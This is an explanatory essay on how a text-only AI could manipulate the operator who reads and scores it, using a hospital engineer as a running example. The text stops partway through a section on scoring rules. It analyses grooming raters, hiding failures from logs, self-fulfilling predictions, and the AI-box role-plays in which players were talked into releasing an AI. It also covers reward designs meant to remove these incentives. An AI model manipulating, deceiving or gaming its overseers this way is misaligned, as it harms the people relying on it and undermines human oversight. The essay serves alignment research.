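# How a text-only AI could manipulate its operator, and which rewards encourage it

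## The argument that text alone can lead an operator into unsafe acts

A text-only AI can only output text for a person to read, and has no control over machinery or access to other computers. Its operator is the person who questions it, reads its answers, and may act on them or score them. People who worry about advanced AI have often proposed this arrangement as a safeguard, since it seems to leave every decision to a human. Doubts about it are just as old. Words change what people do, so an AI that could steer its operator could use the operator's hands, passwords and authority.

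The most restricted kind of text-only AI is the oracle, which can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the confinement is perfect, so the AI can affect the world only through its answers. They write that this influence is the remaining problem.

An engineer who maintains a hospital's slow appointment system might ask an AI, running on a computer with no network connection, how to speed it up. The AI prints an answer. The engineer reads it, scores it from 0 to 10, and may then log in to the live system and change its settings. The score is the AI's reward, which training increases by making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Here, an episode is one question with its answer and score, and the reward count restarts after each episode. Episodes can also be longer. If one lasted a week, Monday's answer could increase the total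 reward by raising Friday's scores.

The engineer can do harm directly by changing the live system, for example by turning off a backup to gain speed. Scoring the answer carries a less obvious risk, because the score shapes the AI that answers next time.

### The argument in steps

1. The AI affects the world only through its answers.
2. The operator acts on some of those answers.
3. Some texts change what the operator does, and some of these work by getting around the operator's judgement.
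4. A training process that selects for reward favours the texts that raise reward.
5. If changing the reader raises reward, and manipulation does this better than honest advice, the process favours manipulative texts.

That the AI acts only through its answers is true by construction, as long as the confinement holds. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, note that the boundary is fuzzy in practice, because anyone can connect a system's text output to a machine that carries it out. That the operator acts on some answers is true of any AI worth running. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an oracle that its operators switch off after each answer, before anyone has read it. Such an oracle gains nothing by manipulating people, but it gains nothing by helping them either, so its answers are worthless. (Their counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only in the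 rare cases where nobody reads the answer, is an attempt to keep the safety and recover the usefulness.)

The dispute begins with step 3. Nobody denies its mild form, that a mistaken answer could lead the engineer to turn off the backup without any manipulation. The stronger form is that text can lead a careful operator to do something they would reject if they knew all the facts and thought it over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several studies in which AI products optimised for engagement encouraged users to take dangerous actions. Most of those users were not professionals guarding a live system, so the studies are only indirect evidence about the engineer.

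Steps 4 and 5 concern the reward. Researchers often look for an incentive with a causal influence diagram, a graph of an AI's decisions, the things they affect and its reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition from earlier work, under which an AI has an incentive to control something when a path in the graph runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. At the hospital, a path runs from the answer, through the engineer's opinion, to the score. That path would disappear if a program instead scored each answer by trying the suggested settings on a test copy.

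An honest explanation also earns its score by changing the engineer's opinion, so earning a score this way does not by itself give the AI an incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a teaching program that chooses the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless without one. The AI has an incentive to manipulate if a manipulative answer scores better on average than an honest one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful answer with all its warnings earns 6 points every time, while a manipulative answer earns 9 if the engineer notices nothing wrong and 0 otherwise. If the chance of noticing is *p*, the manipulative answer earns 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 6 whenever *p* is below one third.

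The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an AI can produce text that leads an operator into unsafe acts. The second is that, under a given reward, the AI scores higher by influencing the operator in this way.

To refute the claim that text alone can lead an operator into unsafe acts, an experiment would have to show that operators with real power over a live system act at least as safely after reading texts picked for their effect as after reading ordinary advice. Even a good experiment would cover only the readers and the AI that took part, and a more capable AI might find texts that a weaker one missed. A single well-documented case would show that some texts can lead some operators to act unsafely, but not how common such texts are or how many operators would give way.

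The incentive claim is easier to refute, and can be checked one reward at a time. It fails for a given reward if the reader's state cannot affect that reward, or if manipulative answers never score higher than honest ones. Finding that a trained AI is honest does not refute it. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may not act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, has low capacity, or settled on a good enough strategy during training and stopped improving. An AI that is honest despite the incentive would count against the further claim that training finds manipulation, which only experiments can settle.

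The claims also depend on each other more than they seem to. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system whose outputs hardly affect people will usually have no incentive to try to change those people, because trying would not increase its reward. In the worked example, *p* is close to 1 for an AI with no skill at manipulation. As its skill grows, *p* falls, and at some point the same reward begins to favour a different kind of answer.

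### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

An answer to the engineer's question could name the setting to change, give a measurement the engineer can repeat, and state the risk. This is persuasion, which means changing someone's mind openly, with reasons they can inspect and reject. Describing the backup as a duplicate when it was the only copy would be deception. Manipulation is broader than deception. It is influence that works by hiding its aim, deceiving, or exploiting a weakness, and it can consist entirely of true sentences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane and mentions real, recent crashes.

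*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) divides the words differently. It uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, treats manipulation as the harmful part of it, and reserves "rational persuasion" for the open kind. The boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation is still almost the same. Rational persuasion relies on evidence that has to survive the reader's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny.

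Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition of manipulation by AI. They describe four axes along which definitions vary.

An AI has an incentive to manipulate its reader if influencing the reader would raise the AI's reward during training. A system may fail to act on this incentive, and a system without it could still produce manipulative text by chance or because it learned to imitate manipulative writing on the internet.

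A system has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, and it doesn't imply consciousness or blame. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Most proposals require knowing how the system represents the world and its own goals, which is hard to determine in a language model.

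**Covertness** is the degree to which the reader is unaware of the attempt to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. Someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But it is unclear what exactly the reader has to be unaware of. The engineer knows that an AI wrote the answer, but may not know that months of scoring have favoured reassuring answers over accurate ones.

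One definition counts an act as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the AI, the engineer might have asked a colleague, or turned off the backup anyway. Some covert influence also seems to do good, such as making organ donation the default choice on a form, although critics say that bypassing a person's deliberation is itself a harm.

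Kenton and colleagues define manipulation in a way that suits a text-only AI. A language agent's communication is manipulative if the human registers it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and at least one of the following caused the response: the message bypassed the human's rational deliberation, the human adopted a faulty mental state, or the human was under pressure because the agent would penalize refusal. Here, the agent's reward shows whether it benefits, which allows the definition to distinguish manipulation from error. A wrong answer that leaves a hospital without its backup but brings the AI no extra reward is a mistake. The same answer is manipulative if it reliably earns the AI a higher score by falsely reassuring the engineer.

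The definition does not require intent, so an investigator does not have to establish what an AI is trying to do, but this also makes the definition broad. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it could include a joke or a story with a twist, as well as graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may move people without informing them and which many would not call manipulation. They accept this because, for safety reasons, they would rather know about such behaviour even when it helps the reader. Their clause on pressure also covers much of what Carroll and colleagues call coercion, so a count of "manipulative" messages under one scheme may differ from a count under the other.

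The word "brainwashing" is looser than any of these. Here, a brainwashing-style message means text that gets its reader to act by changing beliefs, wishes or feelings in a way that bypasses the reader's judgement. It need not involve the captivity or remade personality that the word ordinarily suggests, because the argument requires only one wrong change to a live system. This definition matches Kenton and colleagues' clauses on bypassed deliberation and faulty mental states. It excludes plain threats, because a person who gives in to a threat may be judging the situation well. Philosophers can still dispute what counts as "bypassing", so the label is useful for grouping worrying cases but not for deciding doubtful ones.

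### The role-plays of 2002 and the work that followed

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who proposed to seal an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers. They could not imagine a text that would make them release it. In his account of the dispute, the sceptic replies, "I can always just say no." Yudkowsky offered to test this in a role-play over a private text chat lasting at least two hours. He would play the AI, and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper, who had the power to let the AI out. Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper did not release it.

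Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean played it in July with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later reported playing three more games, after people offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two. The players agreed to reveal only the outcome.

Five games in which the same human played the AI prove little about AI. The early opponents were people already engaged in the debate who had said they could not be persuaded. In the first two games, letting the AI out cost the gatekeeper only $10 or $20 and endangered nobody, so a curious or tired player had less reason to hold out than a real operator would. The secrecy is a larger problem, because no outsider can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds, whether it would work on anyone else, or whether it worked only because this was a game. Yudkowsky calls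 the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If we trust the players' reports, the results do count against the most confident form of the objection, that text could never change the mind of someone who has resolved to refuse.

The written rules, which Yudkowsky drew up after the second game, made the AI player's task easier than it would be in real conditions in some ways and harder in others. The gatekeeper had to keep talking and could not consult friends, which helped the AI player. But the AI player could win only if the gatekeeper knowingly chose to release the AI. A gatekeeper who accepted a dangerous blueprint from the AI, or gave it limited access to the internet, had not lost. The engineer at the hospital could cause this kind of harm just by following the AI's advice, without being asked to release anything.

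In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the oracle proposal. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, they assumed an AI with at least human intelligence, confined to one physical machine. Its operators could reset it, and it received background information through a read-only module. They concluded that an oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still dangerous. They recommended physical controls and more research into understanding and controlling an oracle's motivations.

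Five years later, Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small formal model of this worry. The oracle receives a question and must choose one output from a list, *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ or *e*. The ordinary outputs end the episode. The output *e* eventually leads to the oracle's release, which carries the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward chooses *e*. This result follows from the set-up and is not evidence that a text like *e* exists for any actual reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke say they assume the worst about the oracle's power because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. They mention the role-plays only in a footnote, and their model does not depend on them.

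Kenton and colleagues then dropped the assumption of superhuman intelligence and asked the same question about existing language models. They disputed the view, which they trace to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, that systems which only speak or recommend have relatively little potential to cause harm. They were most concerned that an AI might manipulate a person into giving it better feedback, or talk a gatekeeper into giving it more freedom to act. Only the second resembles the role-plays. The first requires no unusual decision, because the engineer at the hospital fills in the score routinely.

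### Objections

Yudkowsky's sceptics were right that an operator can refuse any particular request. An operator who ignored every answer would be safe, but would have no use for the AI. The operator therefore has to follow some answers and reject others, and manipulative text influences the judgement used to decide which. If the influence is covert, the operator may never think to refuse.

The objection is stronger when the refusal does not depend on judgement in the moment. A hospital can require that every change run on a test copy first, or that nobody touch a backup without a second signature. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose restricting the AI in a similar way. Their low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list of answers that its operators have good reason to think harmless, in the extreme case "yes" or "no". It is hard to see how a single "yes" could talk anyone into anything. However,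 the restriction makes the oracle much less useful, and operators may work around it. If they trust messages of up to 5 bits but need an answer with 1,024 possibilities, they may be tempted to take 5 bits from each of two oracles, and the combined answer can be dangerous even if each half is harmless. A short answer can also cause damage without manipulating anybody, for example if the oracle wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a backup is redundant.

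The argument does not depend on a text generator wanting anything, which answers another common objection, that a system without wants has no reason to manipulate anyone. The training process described in step 4 keeps whatever scores well. Carroll and colleagues mention a possible everyday example. Language models often sound authoritative even when they are wrong, and this may be because the people who rated their answers during training gave higher marks to an authoritative tone. If so, a misleading habit developed without any plan behind it. Kenton and colleagues treat talk of an AI's objective as a way of predicting its behaviour, which can be useful whether or not the AI has anything like a wish.

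The objection is partly right. Steps 4 and 5 don't apply to an AI that has only learned to continue human text and that nobody has selected for its effect on readers. It may still print manipulative passages, because novels and web pages contain them, but no reward favors these passages, and they should not become more effective with further training of the same kind. This protection is easy to lose. Writing about recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues warn that a company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts a system, keeping the versions that earn the most, may select for long-term manipulation even if each round of training rewards only short-term results.

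A more practical proposal is to have someone else read the messages first. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one person could talk to the AI and another evaluate its behaviour, so that the evaluator has not been through the conversation. Others hope to help the reader recognise manipulation instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, and describes manipulation as most dangerous when its target does not fully realise how their judgement is being shaped.

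The difficult question is whether a screener can keep up with a skilled manipulator. In the discussion below his LessWrong post *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that it can, because recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose an attacker drafts many messages, predicts how the reader will respond to each, and sends the one most likely to cause the error it wants. A defender that predicts equally well can examine the message and make the same forecast. If it predicts that the reader will probably go wrong, it can block the message or attach an explanation of the likely mistake.

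The argument assumes that the attacker and defender have equal skill and knowledge, and participants in the discussion pointed out where this may not hold. The attacker has seen all the drafts it rejected, while the defender sees only the message it sent, and a slight slant in one message could be an accident. Christiano answers that over several messages the errors will keep leaning the same way, which will expose the attacker. This is reasonable for a long correspondence but less reassuring for the engineer, who may change the live system after a single message. Another participant, Wei Dai, raised moral and philosophical arguments, where neither the reader nor the reader's AI may be able to tell a sound conclusion from an unsound one. Technical advice is easier to check, since a test copy of the appointment system will expose many bad suggestions regardless of how the message affected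 its reader.

Christiano did not present screening as a complete defence. In the world he imagines, people who send messages also put down deposits or accept legal liability, so an attacker is penalised even when the defender notices too late. Someone who trains an AI could similarly reduce its reward after discovering the damage, as long as the reward has not yet been finalised. He thought the problem, like computer security, was not especially hard in principle but possibly too hard for civilisation to manage in practice.

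A human colleague of the engineer could reasonably screen an AI of roughly human skill, but not one that predicts people much better than people do. The screener would then have to be another AI, which would need its own reward. One option is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a human judge names the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Kenton and colleagues favour trying debate, but they warn that any system with an incentive to convince people may come to deceive them, because a simple lie is sometimes easier to believe than a complicated truth. If the engineer scores the second AI's warnings by how sensible they sound, that AI's reward will again depend on how its text affects the engineer's opinion.

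## Theory of rewards for the operator's approval

Good advice and manipulation can both raise the hospital engineer's score. Which one earns more reward depends on who gives the reward, how far into the future the AI counts it, and how much that person can see. Most of what researchers know about this comes from diagrams and small formal models, which they can analyse without training an AI.

### Paths from the answer to the reward

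*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws its diagrams with squares for the AI's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and other points for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision comes from something the AI knows when it decides. In the hospital's diagram, a dotted arrow runs from the engineer's question to the AI's answer, and solid arrows run from the answer to the engineer's state of mind and from there to the score. The state of mind includes everything about the engineer that could affect the score, such as beliefs about the appointment system, trust in the AI, and mood.

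This path gives the AI what Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call an instrumental control incentive. The AI has this incentive over a variable *X* if choosing its answer's effect on *X*, separately from the answer's other effects, would change its expected reward. In symbols, E[*U*(*X* as after *d*)] ≠ E[*U*] for every policy that maximises reward. *U* is the total reward, and the left side is the expected reward if *X* alone took the value that answer *d* would give it. The incentive is instrumental because controlling *X* is a means to reward. Kenton and colleagues describe such incentives as secondary objectives, which arise in pursuit of a primary one.

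Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram permits a control incentive over *X* if and only if such a path runs through *X*. "Permits" means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive, so a path does not guarantee one. For example, the AI gains nothing by influencing an engineer who gives every answer a 5, even though the diagram is the same as for a careful engineer. A missing path is more informative, because it rules the incentive out. The diagrams also cannot show how strong an incentive is, and their accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what affects what.

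The path depends on the reward target. When the target is the engineer's rating, the path is the one just described, and an experiment supports its last step, from state of mind to rating. In a study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), changing people's beliefs about an AI's capabilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred.

Suppose the hospital instead rewards the AI whenever the engineer applies its suggestion. The AI's answer now affects the engineer's state of mind, which affects the engineer's action, which determines the reward, so the AI has a control incentive over the action as well. When the reward was a rating, turning off the backup earned the AI nothing unless the engineer liked the advice. Now the AI is rewarded for the change itself and gets nothing for the correct answer "leave the settings alone". Companies have commercial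 reasons to choose such targets. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, points to usage-based pricing and retention goals, which depend on what users do after reading an answer.

The third target is a rating by someone who never spoke with the AI. A colleague in another building reads the question and the answer and gives the score. The answer can affect both the engineer's and the colleague's state of mind, but only the colleague's affects the score. The AI therefore has a control incentive over the colleague but not over the engineer, although its answer may still change the engineer as a side effect. This separation is easy to lose. If the colleague asks the engineer whether the advice helped, or reads the engineer's grateful reply, the engineer's state of mind can affect the score again.

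### How far ahead the reward counts

Honest explanation uses the same path, so only comparing scores can show that manipulation earns more. In an invented example scored from 0 to 1, a plain answer scores 0.70. A grooming answer uses some of its space to win the engineer's goodwill. This makes it less useful, so it scores 0.60 now, but it raises every later score to 0.80.

Over *n* questions, plain answers earn 0.7*n*. Grooming on the first question earns 0.6 + 0.8(*n* − 1), which equals 0.8*n* − 0.2.

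| Questions counted | Plain answers | Grooming first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 7.80 |

Grooming earns less total reward than not grooming if the AI counts only one question, the same if it counts two, and more if it counts three or more. In general, if grooming lowers the reward by *c* now and raises it by *g* on each later question, it earns more in total when the number of questions counted, *n*, is greater than 1 + *c*/*g*. Many training methods have no fixed cut-off and instead multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. In this example, where *c* equals *g*, grooming earns more if the questions never end and γ is above one half.

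Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their theorem covers a person who can be in one of two states of mind, where the AI can permanently switch them from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, an AI that maximises total reward over a long enough horizon has an incentive to cause the switch. The grooming example meets this condition, since 0.80 is higher than 0.70. The size of the gap affects only how long the horizon has to be.

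Other manipulation raises the reward immediately, unless the engineer notices. On this scale, a manipulative answer that scores 0.90, or 0 if noticed, has a higher expected score than an answer that scores 0.70 when the probability *p* that the engineer notices is below two ninths, or about 22%. If the questions are independent, the horizon doesn't affect which answer is better rewarded, because repeating the choice *n* times multiplies both expected totals by *n*. Shortening the horizon to a single question therefore removes the incentive for grooming but not the incentive for this kind of manipulation.

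The result changes if an engineer who notices manipulation gives that answer 0 and never uses the AI again. One manipulative answer followed by plain ones then earns an average of (1 − *p*)(0.9 + 0.7(*n* − 1)), against 0.7*n* for plain answers throughout. The threshold is still 22% for one question, but it falls below 3% for ten because the AI risks losing nine more scores. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives clickbait as a similar example. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a recommender that counts only today's click will choose it, while one that also counts later clicks may not. The paper concludes that no change in how far ahead a system counts rewards is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

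In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten the horizon without making the AI useless at long tasks. Their method trains the AI to maximise only the current step's reward. An overseer supplies the foresight by adding a reward for steps that look useful for the future. They prove that an AI trained this way has control incentives over the current state and reward but not over later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates incentives over all of them. The AI would no longer benefit from grooming. However, it still has an incentive to make the overseer think that a step will turn out well. The method also reduces performance, because the AI cannot learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise as good. Designs that cut off the reward at the end of an episode use a similar idea.

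The horizon of a commercial system can be hard to identify. According to *Position*, feedback training usually relies on people comparing responses within a single session, which favours answers that feel supportive at the time. This strongly rewards immediate flattery but gives little direct reward for grooming. Developers can still lengthen the horizon from outside the training process if they choose between versions by user retention.

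### Raters who see only part of what happened

The manipulative answer in the last example depended on the engineer not noticing something. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied why this happens even when the rater reasons sensibly. In their model, the AI sees the full state of the world, while the human sees only part of it. The human forms a belief about what probably happened and usually prefers the course of events with the higher expected value under that belief. The training process then treats these preferences as if the human had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, it selects the AI whose behaviour looks best to the human, which may not be the AI that behaves best.

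Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent value of what happened exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. An AI shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another AI if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the human. The definition does not require the AI to intend anything.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI installs software and the human reads only a log. The AI can add an instruction that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the human does not know whether the AI skipped it or hid a failed installation. If the human thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training favours hiding. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of suspicion at which the AI should stop hiding errors, and in their simulations the behaviour changed at exactly that level.

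A text-only AI could have the same effect by giving the engineer commands to run. Suppose that a successful change is worth 0.80, a failure with a visible error message is worth 0.20 because the engineer can repair it, and a hidden failure is worth nothing. If the engineer sees a clean log and believes with probability *q* that it hides a failure, the AI earns 0.8(1 − *q*). The AI therefore earns more by hiding a failure than by showing it whenever *q* is below 75%. At *q* = 25%, a hidden failure earns 0.60, which is 0.60 more than it is worth.

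More suspicion would discourage hiding, but it would also lower the score for every honest success with a clean log. An honest AI might then bury the engineer in detail to prove that nothing went wrong. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where the AI reduces the human's underestimation while doing worse at the actual task. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step. They also compare two AIs in a setting where events determine what the human observes. One looks optimal to the human but isn't, and the other is optimal but doesn't look it. They prove that, relative to the second, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

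The theorem assumes that what the human observes depends on the state of the world and not directly on the AI's actions. It therefore leaves out a text-only AI that writes its own account of what happened, and such an AI has more room to mislead. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's savings and reports gains while the savings shrink, but they do not analyse this case.

They also tested a partial repair, which builds the human's limited view into the training process. In four simulated cases where ordinary training missed the best behaviour, the corrected process found it in three, one of them by luck. The repair requires the designer to know what the human believes after each observation, which is difficult even for one engineer. In some cases, no analysis of the ratings can tell a safe reward from an unsafe one, because the ratings lack the necessary information.

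### Preferences that the AI can change

An engineer who saw a hidden failure would judge it bad by their own standards. The problem is harder when the AI changes those standards. If talking to the AI changes a user's preferences, an instruction to "serve the user's preferences" does not specify whether the earlier or later ones count.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to drop that rule and order fast food. Whether the assistant agrees or refuses, it overrides one of her preferences. In a second version, the assistant is trained for Alice's future satisfaction and learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging better habits. She ends up satisfied and approves of the influence, though it would have horrified her at the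 start.

To analyse such cases, the paper replaces the usual single reward function with a family of them, written *R*_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects their judgement of what the AI does. Each action can change both the world and θ. In the paper's simplest example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob's original self rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total after *n* exposures is 100(*n* − 2). Doing nothing earns 0, so influencing Bob earns more from the third exposure onwards. The same happens in the grooming example, but this time Bob really does prefer the result.

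Original Bob would want the AI never to show him this material, and influenced Bob would want it always to do so. The fact that the AI created influenced Bob's preferences may not be enough reason to discount them. The paper points out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, a patient may dislike the first sessions of a therapy and later be glad of them. The mathematics doesn't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

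The paper compares eight targets that a designer might choose.

| Target | What the AI tries to achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High ratings at each step from the person as they are then | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | A high rating of everything from the person as they are at the end | Ignores the person's earlier objections |
| Initial reward | A high rating by the person's original preferences | Can lock those preferences in, and can still favour influence |
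| Natural shifts reward | A high rating by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | High ratings at each step, without altering how preferences would have developed | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | A high rating of the current step | Leaves immediate influence and reduces capability |
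| Privileged reward | A high rating by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone must choose the set |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that every possible set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The paper argues that the initial reward can still encourage manipulation, even though an AI that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. It gives an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An AI serving his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, changing his preferences along the way and making him miserable. According to the paper, common training on human comparisons is closest to the final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. If the response has persuaded an annotator, the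 comparison reflects only the annotator's changed view.

These examples prove that each target can fail, but they don't show how often. The hospital question is easier than most because the engineer wants appointments to load quickly and the backup to survive, and an answer about a database is unlikely to change either wish. The ambiguity is more serious when the AI's advice affects how much risk the engineer will accept. For example, an engineer who gradually stops caring about backups may honestly give high ratings to advice that removes them.

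### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to have someone other than the operator rate the AI, so that it can't raise its reward by influencing what the operator thinks. If these raters are replaced often, they are also harder to groom. But someone who never spoke with the AI usually knows less about the operator's situation, which makes deceptive inflation more likely. The engineer might know that the supposedly redundant backup is the only copy, while the colleague in another building does not. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) also found in *Alignment Tampering* that raters who choose the better answers can reinforce a bias they never preferred, if those answers happen to contain it.

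A program can replace the rater. Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider a recommender that earns reward for clicks and may therefore show posts that stir up its readers, because this makes their clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, but would still be rewarded for choosing posts the user already likes. The model has to predict what the original user would click, without the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. A fixed model becomes outdated when the user changes their mind for good reasons, which brings back the lock-in problem.

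A second approach penalises the AI for changing people. In the grooming example, a single penalty of 0.50 only postpones the problem, because grooming still earns a higher total reward after seven questions. A penalty of 0.10 on every later question would remove the gain however many questions follow. But an honest answer that teaches the engineer how the system works may also raise later scores, and the same penalty would discourage it.

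The penalty also needs a baseline. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues notes that if change is measured from the person's starting point, all learning counts as harm, even when a newspaper reader becomes better informed. Measuring from what would have happened without the AI is fairer, but nobody observed that outcome, so it has to be estimated. This baseline also assumes that the outcome would have been acceptable, although people can become misinformed or more extreme without an AI.

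The designer can ignore any reward that the AI gains by causing the change, instead of penalising the change itself. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) designed a training target that does this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They first identify the parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs, and call these parts *delicate*. They then calculate the reward each action would earn if the delicate parts developed as they would have after some default action. The AI still earns reward for effects that don't pass through the delicate parts.

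They illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long route earns 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is in the way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Under the new target, the calculation treats the person as still standing on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short route, because it responds to the delicate state without an incentive to change it.

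The same calculation makes grooming unprofitable. If the engineer's trust is the delicate part and a plain answer is the default, the calculation holds trust at the level that plain answers would produce. Grooming then earns 0.60 on the first question and 0.70 on each later one. Its total over *n* questions is 0.7*n* − 0.1, which is 0.10 less than plain answers earn at every horizon.

Immediate manipulation is harder to remove this way. The engineer's rating depends on what they think of the answer, so if the designer declared the engineer's whole state of mind delicate, every path from the answer to the rating would be cut, and brilliant and useless answers would earn the same reward. The designer has to separate the engineer's understanding of the advice, which should affect the score, from any unwarranted reassurance, which should not. Otherwise the hospital needs a different reward, such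 as the speed of a test copy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that choosing what counts as delicate is partly a moral decision. The designer may also be unable to observe something like trust. Beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot measure the required effects, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

Even a correct calculation protects people only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that an AI with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed but did not stop the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Similarly, an engineer could come to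 trust an AI too much by reading a long run of confident answers, even if the AI gains nothing from that trust.

### From an incentive to behaviour

All these results describe what a reward favours, but a particular AI may not act on it. A causal influence diagram treats the AI as if it were maximising its reward, which Everitt and colleagues call "a kind of fiction" for systems that have finished training and no longer receive rewards. They defend the assumption because such a system may still act as if it were pursuing the reward it had during training.

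Recent tests of language models suggest that an incentive's effect also depends on its form. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) evaluated frontier models on six tasks. Incentives influenced the models' behaviour in bargaining and committee tasks, where they were built into the structure of the task. In an email-sorting task, where the prompt merely stated an incentive, the models did not respond to it, as the researchers had predicted. These incentives were present during use and were not training rewards, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about the engineer's scores.

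Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues warn in *MONA* that a model could have acquired a "character" from other parts of its training, which might lead it to pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

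## Theory of rewards for accurate predictions

The hospital could reward the AI for accurate predictions instead of for people's ratings. Suppose the engineer asks how many hours the appointment system will be down next month. The AI prints a number, and at the end of the month a program compares it with the recorded downtime. Flattery cannot raise this score directly, because the program only compares the two numbers.

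But the engineer still reads the number and has a month to act on it. A forecast of 20 hours might lead to an urgent repair, while a forecast of zero might lead the engineer to put off maintenance. Because these decisions affect whether the forecast proves accurate, the AI can still gain reward by influencing the engineer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts a share price of zero in a week's time. If enough traders trust it, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the AI earns full reward for accuracy. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, which becomes true because people read it and act on it.

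### Proper scoring rules

Researchers usually reward forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Let *F* be the quantity the AI forecasts, such as the hours of downtime, and let *o* be its answer. A scoring rule *S*(*F*, *o*) sets the reward after the program has measured *F*. The rule is proper if the expected reward is highest at *o* = E(*F*), the average value of *F* given what the AI knows. It is strictly proper if no other answer does as well. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, gives the matching condition for probabilities, which is that a forecaster who believes *q* expects a lower score from reporting any other probability.

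A common proper rule is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. Its expected value splits into two parts:

E[−(*F* − *o*)²] = −Var(*F*) − (E(*F*) − *o*)²

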